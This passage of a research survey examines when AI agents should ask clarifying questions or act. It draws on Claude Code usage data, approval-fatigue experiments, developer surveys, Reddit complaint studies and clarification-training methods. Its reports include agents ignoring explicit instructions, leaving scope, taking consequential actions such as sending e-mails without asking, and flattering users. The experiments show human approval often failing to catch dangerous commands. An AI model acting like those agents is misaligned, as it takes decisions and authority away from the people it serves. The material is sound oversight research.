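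These incidents don't show how often agents go wrong. Benning says her agent works perfectly 90% of the time, but that is one person's impression. Journalists also choose striking cases, and all of these left visible evidence, such as a confirmation e-mail or a message from a colleague. Mac found out only because an employee told him. Cases without such evidence, such as an agent booking a non-refundable room without mentioning the alternative, are unlikely to be reported.

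### How often Claude Code asks and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published record of how people work with an agent. It covers Claude Code and, separately, agents that other companies build with Anthropic's models. In 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more as tasks grew more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

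A language model then read samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and grouped the reasons. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
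| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 48% of its stops, the agent asked the person to decide something, either by offering a choice of approaches or by asking about a vague request. Choices between approaches were more common. Most clarification benchmarks don't test such choices, because they delete a fact and check whether the agent asks for it. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing information or correct a mistake.

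Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each action. They did so in over 40% of sessions by their 750th session, compared with roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

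That is plausible, but the most experienced users in this data are an unusual group. The analysis, which Anthropic published in February 2026, included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such people may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic also notes that they may take on harder tasks, and that its default settings required new users to approve each action.

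The figures don't show whether Claude Code asks when it should. A complex task has more steps, so an agent has more occasions to stop even if it is no better at judging when it needs to. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. The records also lack a complete version of each instruction to compare with, so they can't be used to count the gaps that the agent filled without asking.

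Among the agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people check less where the agent has more to decide.

### Who makes the decisions in real sessions

A later analysis comes closer to measuring the person's share of the outcome. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a language model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. It classified the decisions as planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which files to change. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and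 20% of the execution decisions.

This method applies the decision count from the Lisbon example at a very large scale, and it has the same problems of how to weight decisions and which ones to include. Also, the model can list only decisions that leave some trace in the session. If neither the user nor Claude mentions a limit on login attempts, the decision not to have one probably isn't on the list. The user's share of all the choices in the finished program could therefore be well below these figures.

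Dividing work into planning and execution can also make the agent's part sound more technical than it is. For example, Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, although that choice may determine who can maintain the program for years afterward.

Each user message set off about 10 actions on average. The number fell to about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Messages from users whom the model rated as experts in the task typically set off 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Under a strict definition of success that required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher.

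These results fit the experiments in which agents did worse after researchers removed details from an instruction. But the model rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions and by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that was going badly could therefore lead to a lower expertise rating as well as a worse outcome. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and subject matter, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

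### What a 93% approval rate means

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's article on auto mode, the feature that replaces these prompts with an automatic check, says in a single sentence that users accept 93% of the prompts. It also says that frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work.

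A high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people have little influence. If an agent proposes only sensible commands, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, and Anthropic says that most approval prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The reviewer's influence depends on whether they would reject a bad one.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

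Ordinary users approved 97% of everyday prompts, and testers approved 86% of dangerous ones. The two groups differ, but the small gap suggests that approval depends only weakly on what the prompt contains. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and developers may well be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

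A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 97% of the time conveys roughly 0.19 bits, using the measure of uncertainty applied earlier to the traveller's two airports. The answer to a plan, with 39% rejected, conveys roughly 0.96 bits, about five times as much. One reason may be that a plan describes choices a person has views on, such as the approach, while a permission prompt shows a single command.

Permission prompts give the person formal authority over every command, but real authority only if they consider what they are approving.

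### When developers step in

Developers' own accounts are consistent with these records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, recruiting them through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones. About half of the respondents used agents daily, and 79% named Claude Code among the agents they used most.

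Respondents most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Fewer stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command (34%). Majorities wanted an agent to pause for ambiguous instructions (57%) and for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%).

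Agents in UnderSpecBench, by contrast, were hardly more likely to stop when the instruction mentioned a production system.

Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approved seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. For at least one of the seven, 64% did so often. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

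How much autonomy agents got depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2.1%. Two people who give the same instruction to the same agent may therefore determine different amounts of the outcome, because one watches the agent work and the other doesn't. An experiment with a single type of simulated user can't measure these differences between people.

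### What people complain about, and what they forget

Complaints show which decisions people mind losing to an agent. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carried out a task in a way the person didn't expect, and excluded general complaints and cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. A language model found such failures in 4,367 posts, which described 6,623 instances. The researchers sorted these into 23 categories, and the table shows the ones closest to gap-filling.

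| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or approved plan | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the task's scope | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Made a plan the user didn't expect, such as an overcomplicated one | 1.8% |
| Asked when it should have proceeded | 1.2% |

People reported agents that failed to ask over three times as often as agents that asked needlessly. The first problem isn't necessarily three times as common, because few people would post about an annoyance as minor as an unnecessary question, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found.

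The researchers tested how well such reports reflect experience in a second study with 73 people who often used agents. They first asked participants to describe a time an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced something similar. Every category had happened to at least one participant. The difference between the two methods was clearest for flattery, which nobody had mentioned beforehand but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced.

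How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the estimates of experience are rough, but they are enough to show that neither posts nor unprompted memories can replace a count.

Participants also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories). They considered taking a consequential action without asking both serious and hard to notice. People can report only the failures they notice, so surveys probably undercount such failures.

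To prevent a failure from happening again, participants most often suggested changing their instructions (36% of suggestions). When an agent had overstepped its authority, they more often suggested changing permissions.

### Sending an e-mail without showing it first

An agent can do what someone asked and still leave them unhappy. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) selected 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 students who had filled in a screening survey. Each completed five tasks with OpenClaw: finding a payment deadline, e-mailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which file to submit for an assignment. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

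| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an e-mail | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the e-mail without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which they define as regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorized, even though the result was good.

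The definition doesn't quite fit the e-mail task, whose scenario included sending the message. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the e-mail once it was written, but still wanted to review it first in case a detail needed adding or removing. The student had decided to send an e-mail but not what it should say, and could judge the wording only after seeing it. Because this preference formed during the work, no clarifying question at the start would have revealed it. The e-mail task also got the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the regret may have been about quality.

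Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people object more to actions that they can't undo and that others see than to high stakes as such. The submission check had the highest stakes, but students trusted the agent with it and rarely wanted it to ask first. They could still check the agent's answer before submitting. However, the two tasks differ in several ways, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't show which difference mattered.

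Eight students were surprised that the agent also saved the schedule as a file, and one complained that it had not mentioned this. The file was harmless, and telling the students in one sentence would probably have been enough.

People may judge delegation differently in advance. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. Yet communication was the area where the Virginia Tech students most wanted the agent to stop.

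The two findings are compatible if people will hand over most of the work but want to keep the last step. In their written answers, Wheeler and colleagues' respondents often preferred that the AI do much of a task while a person kept oversight or the final decision. But they were rating imagined agents, whereas the students had just watched an agent send an e-mail in their name.

People who trusted the agent, had used AI for the same task before or expected savings tended to prefer automation more strongly, while those who feared losing personal fulfilment tended to prefer it less. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. These answers are about scenarios, so they don't show how people would react if an agent actually posted their bank balance at work.

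### Where experience and experiments differ

Field evidence supports several laboratory findings, including that agents easily pick the wrong target and that finishing a task is weak evidence that the agent stayed within bounds. But agents in many benchmarks hardly ever ask questions, while Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it. The model probably explains part of this difference, since Claude Haiku 4.5 also asked more than the other models in UnderSpecBench. Another part is that someone is usually there to answer. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a question causes little delay. Agents in experiments often work alone, more like the longest Claude Code turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

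Experiments also make written instructions look more reliable than users find them. In AM-Bench and in the paired test by Qu and colleagues, agents nearly always respected stated limits. On Reddit, ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common of 23 types of failure. That ranking doesn't show how often agents ignore instructions, and annoyed users are more likely to post. But real sessions are also longer and contain more instructions than benchmark tasks, and Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models follow each requirement less reliably as a prompt gets longer. The broader category that includes ignoring instructions and departing from a plan fell from 31% of reports to 21% over the 18 months, perhaps because newer models follow instructions better.

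People also think of authorization more broadly than most benchmarks define it. A benchmark that lists forbidden actions would not treat an e-mail the user told the agent to send as a violation, but the students still wanted a chance to stop it.

Irreversible actions are much rarer in ordinary use than in benchmarks designed around them. Anthropic analyzed almost a million tool calls by other companies' agents and classified 0.8% as irreversible. But if each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 40 calls would include at least one irreversible call about 27% of the time. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending messages to customers, so most tasks would have none and a few would have many.

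## Methods for deciding when and what to ask

People complain about agents that act without asking and, less often, about agents that ask unnecessarily. A method for deciding when to ask has to weigh these two mistakes against each other. A simple rule from decision theory is to ask a question when its expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking it.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the Lisbon traveller hasn't said where they want to stay. The agent estimates a 0.7 probability that they want a hotel near the venue and a 0.3 probability that they want one in the old town. Booking the right hotel is worth 10 to the traveller and answering a question is worth −2, in a unit that covers both money and annoyance. If the agent doesn't ask, its best guess is a hotel near the venue.

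| | Wrong room can't be refunded (costs 20) | Wrong room can be changed (still worth 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 |
| Ask, then book | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The agent is equally unsure in both columns, but it should ask only if the room is non-refundable.

If p is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, V the value of a right guess, W the value of a wrong one and c the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

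(1 − p)(V − W) > c

The left side is the expected loss from guessing. Decision theorists call it the expected value of perfect information, because it is the most anyone should pay to remove the doubt completely. It is 0.3 × 30 = 9 for the non-refundable room and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the changeable one, compared with a cost of 2 for asking. The agent should therefore book a non-refundable room without asking only if it is more than 93% sure, while for a changeable room it can always go with the more likely option.

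The agent may also be able to book a refundable rate. If that costs the traveller the equivalent of 0.5 more, booking it without asking yields 8.3, which is better than asking. If the traveller is on a plane all afternoon while prices rise, the cost of a question might be 10. Asking would then yield 0, and even the risky booking would be slightly better.

These numbers are invented. An agent has to estimate for itself the probability of each reading, the loss from a wrong guess and the burden of a question. Most methods that researchers have built estimate the probabilities. The rules that developers write for their models deal more with the loss and the burden.

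### The rules developers write

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, tells them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. In a conversation, the model should usually do at least part of the task, state its assumptions and invite the user to correct them. It should ask first when a mistake could be serious or when it can't make a plausible guess.

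For agents, OpenAI adds the idea of a scope of autonomy. This is an understanding of which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or using data), and when it must pause for clarification or approval. Both the person's instructions and the product in which the agent runs can set the scope.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Claude should also respect unstated standards, such as staying in the programming language the person is already using. It should look for the most plausible reading and ask when a request is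 genuinely ambiguous, but not check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid delays from waiting on long tasks where it reasonably can, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making choices that are visible and reversible. It considers a pause most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

Both companies describe roughly the calculation above but emphasize different parts of it. OpenAI relies more on limits set in advance, and Anthropic more on the model's judgement of what the person meant. The difference matters for a request such as "Delete the old branch". If an agreed scope excludes deletion, the agent has to stop, however sure it is about which branch the person means. Without a scope, the outcome depends on whether the model notices that several branches fit. Under both approaches, the agent would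 simply choose the traveller's plane seat.

Neither company attaches numbers to its rules, and publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In UnderSpecBench, models from both companies acted almost as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

### Rewarding questions that bring information

Developers can use reinforcement learning to try to improve a model's judgement about when and what to ask. This method scores the model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely, but questions are hard to score. Scoring only the finished task gives little indication of which questions helped, and using another model to judge the questions can reward those that merely sound good.

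Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, score a question by how much its answer helps a model predict what the person wants. They tested the idea on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses a shop's or airline's tools. A second, much smaller model, the clarifier, watches the agent. Training works as follows:

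1. The agent calls a tool and sees the result. The clarifier reads the history so far and generates several possible questions, or decides that none is needed.
2. A simulated user answers each question. This user is deliberately strict and gives details only in reply to a specific, relevant question, since otherwise the clarifier could earn a reward with a vague one.
3. The clarifier computes how probable the user's true goal looks with the question and answer in the history, and how probable it looks without them. The difference is the reward.
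4. Training makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely.

If x is the history, Q the question, A the answer and G the true goal, which is L tokens long, the reward is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

This reward is closely related to the information score for AI-assisted writing, but it measures what one answer adds instead of what a whole prompt adds. Not asking earns zero, so asking is better only if the answer makes the goal easier to predict. After 200 training steps, the average reward was about 0.15, meaning each token of the true goal had become roughly 16% more probable.

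The researchers trained the clarifier on retail tasks only and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with five different models as the agent. The clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task and adding 0.3 steps overall. An untrained clarifier about five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and did not improve success, which was 23.0%.

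These gains are small, partly because most of the agents' failures had nothing to do with missing information. The agent Qwen3-8B succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with the vague instruction and only 18.0% with the user's full intent. The clarifier brought it to 17.8%, nearly all the improvement that the full intent gave. On the airline tasks, the clarifier beat the full instruction by 17.3% to 16%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the agent handling details better when they arrive gradually, but the gap is less than one task out of 50.

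Changing the reward to one based on another model's opinion of the question's quality resulted in an average success rate of 13.2%, which was worse than having no clarifier.

Information gain, however, doesn't account for how much a wrong guess costs. Suppose an agent is evenly split between an aisle and a window seat, and 95% sure which card to use. Asking about the seat resolves one bit of uncertainty and asking about the card only 0.29 bits, so an agent that maximizes information gain would ask about the seat. But if a wrong seat costs the traveller €5 and a wrong card €90, as in the earlier example, asking about the seat saves €2.50 on average and asking about the card saves €4.50.

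### CIGAsk's two rewards

Information gain scores the questions a model asks, but gives little guidance on when it should have asked one and didn't. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), a September preprint, adds a second reward for the decision whether to ask. The paper uses this method, CIGAsk, to train models to answer questions about tables, passages and general knowledge.

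The first reward, counterfactual information gain, is for how the model asks. A copy of the model, frozen before this stage of training, estimates how probable the correct answer is, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for more context, learned nothing and gave the wrong number. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

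The second reward is based on whether the model asks at all. It requires labels marking each training query as ambiguous or not.

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers then removed each reward in turn. The results below are for a seven-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

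| Training | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only the reward for how it asks | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Only the reward for whether it asks | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The table supports the claim that the rewards teach different skills. The reward for whether to ask mainly made the model ask more questions. The information reward mainly improved how the model used the replies, since its answer score after asking was 0.768 with that reward and 0.700 without it.

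The 26% in the last column is a bigger problem than it looks because only about 16% of the queries in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, roughly six in ten of the model's questions went to users whose query was already clear. The model asked less often on unfamiliar trivia questions, about 6–9% of the time.

When the model under training scored its own questions, instead of a frozen reference copy scoring them, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries. Li and colleagues argue that the reward drifts if the same model earns and computes it. Deng and colleagues' clarifier also computes its own reward, yet that reward rose steadily, so the problem may depend on the task or on other details of the training.

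CIGAsk has no tools and takes no actions, so these results may not carry over to an agent that books hotels. Its simulated user also knows the right answer and always cooperates. The second reward penalizes a missed question as much as a needless one, though in the non-refundable booking above a missed question would hurt the traveller far more. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the model the penalty for asking a question as an input, so the same model can ask freely in one setting and rarely in another.

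### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent that searches 1,000 products for a specific shirt may be unsure that it has picked the right one. An agent told only "find me a shirt" may also be unsure, but more searching won't resolve its doubt. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two cases. For tool calls, Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the model's own predictions, and choose questions by their expected value.

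In the June preprint *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tries to get agents to ask for clarification when they need it, using only a prompt, so the method works with commercial models whose inner workings are closed. Before each action, the agent rates how underspecified the request is, from 0 (only one reading) through 0.5 (at least one preference left open) to 1 (critical details missing). It then chooses an action and separately rates its confidence in that action. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

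He tested the method on shopping tasks and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the instructions in each set. With all five models, the two ratings identified underspecified tasks better than a single confidence score did, as measured by F1. F1 combines the share of underspecified tasks that the agent caught with the share of its questions that were justified. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a single score and no memory of earlier scores.

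But the absolute scores are low, with F1 averaging 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.455 on the shopping tasks. An agent that asked every time would score 0.67 on either, because half of the tasks are underspecified. The comparison is a little unfair, since that agent would be a nuisance, but it shows that the ratings are far from reliable. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the underspecified requests, and most of its questions were about complete ones. GLM-4.7 asked about 82.9% of the underspecified requests.

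Monitoring for gaps may also distract the agent. Across five benchmarks, including three with no deliberate gaps, average task success was 28.6% with a single confidence score, 27.8% when the agent could also see its earlier scores, and 27.0% with the two separate ratings. Matsnev read cases where only the new method failed and found that the agent had spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete. Chance could explain much of the small average drop, since he ran each task only once per model and method. On REAL, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the drop was much larger, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

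In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) have one agent edit the code while another, the intent agent, watches for missing information, so that neither has to do both jobs at once. They tested this on a version of SWE-bench Verified with underspecified issues, similar to the one in Ambig-SWE. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the pair fixed 69.40% of issues, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

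According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article summarizing the paper, the same model fixed 54.80% of the underspecified issues when it couldn't ask and 70.40% when it had the complete versions. The pair therefore closed almost the whole gap. It asked questions on 68.8% of the issues, averaging three per issue. On the other 31.2%, it fixed 76.92%, almost the same as the 77.56% the agent fixed when it couldn't ask.

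In counts rather than percentages, the pair fixed 120 of the 156 issues on which it asked nothing, and the agent that couldn't ask fixed 121 of them. On the other 344 issues, the pair fixed 227 and the agent that couldn't ask fixed 153. So the questions helped a great deal where the pair asked them, and on the whole it lost nothing by not asking about the rest.

Timing probably contributed. About 85% of the pair's questions came in the early and middle stages of the work, while a single agent asked 44% of its questions late, after it had probably committed to an approach. The blog article also reports that another model, Kimi K2.6, asked questions on 87% of issues in the two-agent setup, with nearly nine questions each, and also fixed 69.40% of issues overall.

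The scaffold does much worse when gaps are harder to spot than in a summary that leaves out most of a bug report. On ClarifyCodeBench, a version of it found only 24% of the deleted facts on average. In *HiL Bench*, where obstacles such as contradictory information appear only as the agent explores, no leading model recovered more than a fraction of its full-information performance when it had to decide for itself whether to ask.

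### Asking only about what matters

Information gain weights every uncertainty by its size. Two other methods are meant to estimate whether an answer would change the work, which is closer to the decision rule.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions about vague software issues before a coding agent starts work. To find out which missing information matters, they first removed different kinds of information from issues and recorded whether the agent still succeeded on 700 of the shortened versions. They then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among its contributors, to estimate how much each kind helped. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the strongest association with success.

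They also studied which questions people could answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer. Someone who reports a bug can easily share the stack trace, the record of where a program failed, but usually can't say in what order internal components run. Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the user could see, copy or run.

CLARITI's reward has four equal parts: not asking about what the issue already states, not reusing generic questions, asking answerable questions, and asking about the kinds of information that matter most. A set of questions that scores too low on one part earns nothing and isn't scored on the next part. The table shows results on 250 shortened issues, all attempted by the same coding agent.

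| Who asked the questions | Issues fixed | Questions per issue | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| Nobody, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI therefore did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, as their success differed by three issues. This is a good result for a model with eight billion parameters. More than a quarter of CLARITI's questions were about errors, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

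Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the fifth row that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. That may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it. GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions and almost the same share were answerable, yet the agent fixed more issues. Something else may have gone wrong in training the version without that reward.

The paper's claim that people most often leave out information of only moderate value is also doubtful. In the text, expected behaviour is the most common gap, missing from 65% of vague issues, and error information is missing from 33%. The two figures are swapped in the paper's table. If the table is right, people most often leave out error information, which is also the most important kind.

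CONTRA tests whether a question matters by running code. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, an October preprint, apply it to programming requests such as Orchid's ambiguous "product of the digits" task:

1. A model lists as many possible questions as it can, over several rounds, and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that have nothing to do with what the program should do, or that the request already answers.
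3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on some input, and at least two programs in each group agree on theirs. For 3526, the programs that multiply all the digits would return 180 and those that multiply only the odd ones 15.
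5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to five, and drops any that an earlier answer has settled.

Older methods generate several programs from the original request and ask only if the programs differ, so they can't detect a gap that the model always fills the same way. Richter and Papadakis call this problem semantic collapse. CONTRA's step 3 avoids it by making the model write programs for both answers, including the one it wouldn't have chosen.

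Across four models, CONTRA's average F1 on ClarifyCodeBench was 41.2%, against 27.3% for the best alternative, the Ask or Assume scaffold. About 45% of CONTRA's questions matched a missing fact listed by the annotators, and it found 38% of those facts. Running the programs removes unnecessary questions but also some good ones. When the researchers skipped this step with GPT-5-mini, the share of missing facts found rose from 35% to 39%, but the share of questions that were justified fell from 36% to 28%.

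The test also treats every change in behaviour alike, whether it affects a rare input or the whole program. And it needs outcomes that are easy to try out. An agent can run six small programs in seconds, but it can't book six hotels to see which differences the traveller would notice. The nearest equivalent is to compare the options before paying and ask only if the two readings lead to different bookings.

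### When the person has no settled preference

All of these methods assume that there is an answer to find. Deng and colleagues reward movement towards the user's true goal, and CIGAsk rewards movement towards the correct answer. Neither reward is defined when the user has not yet formed a preference, as with a traveller who has never thought about where to stay in Lisbon.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people instead of asking them to write a prompt or label examples. Depending on the version, the model asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. The researchers call this generative elicitation, because the model generates the questions and examples as it goes.

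"Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" tested interviews in which a language model asks people about their preferences. The interviews covered three problems: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which e-mail addresses a website should accept. After each interview, a model used the transcript to predict the participant's judgements on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than the prompts people wrote for themselves, and participants generally found that they took less effort. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

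Preference elicitation is meant to produce that last result, but it complicates the measurement. If a question about hungry children leads someone to decide that stealing bread is sometimes acceptable, the interview has helped form the judgement it is then used to predict. A high score therefore can't show whether the person already held that preference before the interview.

Much of the later research has focused on discovery. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to ask people about their preferences before it answers. After two rounds of training, a judge preferred its responses to the original model's in 72% of tasks. But language models played the people, each with a written profile of preferences that the questioner couldn't see. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) chooses the question it expects to reduce the model's uncertainty the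 most, which works well for games such as Twenty Questions and for inferring a person's tastes. Both methods were tested on profiles or secret words that were fixed before the first question, so neither test shows what happens when a person is still making up their mind.

The decision rule also changes when the person has no preference yet. In the hotel example, 0.7 and 0.3 were the probabilities of two preferences, one of which the traveller already had. If the traveller has neither, asking "near the venue or in the old town?" may get an arbitrary answer. Showing them a room in each place, with prices and walking times, would probably be more useful because they would have something to react to.

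Some evidence from real use fits this. The Virginia Tech students wanted to see their e-mail before the agent sent it, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. The agent has to write the draft or plan and the person has to read it, so this step makes most sense when the work is easy to redo and the final action is hard to reverse. That is true of an e-mail to a professor but probably not of a seat on a two-hour flight.

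### Objections to asking

The most obvious objection to asking questions is that they burden people. The evidence above suggests that an agent can ask fewer without losing much, since CLARITI did as well with three questions as GPT-5 did with five. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions per task, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

However, these studies count questions, not the time people spend on them. In one question, GPT-5 nano asked for the complete steps for building a PDF, the exact commands and any custom scripts. Answering that one question could take the person half an hour. The counts also don't reflect when a question arrives. A person who is still at the keyboard can answer in seconds, but a question that arrives an hour later may hold up the work until they next look.

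People also can't answer every question. The decision rule is easy to adjust for this. If a is the probability that the person can give a useful answer, and the agent otherwise falls back on its best guess, it should ask when

a(1 − p)(V − W) > c

For the non-refundable room, 9a has to exceed 2, so the question is worth asking if the traveller has at least a 23% chance of knowing the answer. For a smaller mistake, even a small chance of "I don't know" can mean the question isn't worth asking. The formula optimistically assumes that a useless answer does no harm. In Zhao and colleagues' retail tasks, the newest models sometimes went ahead after an answer that couldn't identify the right account.

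Researchers have only a rough idea of what people can answer. In CLARITI's training, a question counts as unanswerable if the original bug report doesn't contain the answer, but the person who wrote the report might know more than they included, or might have forgotten what they did.

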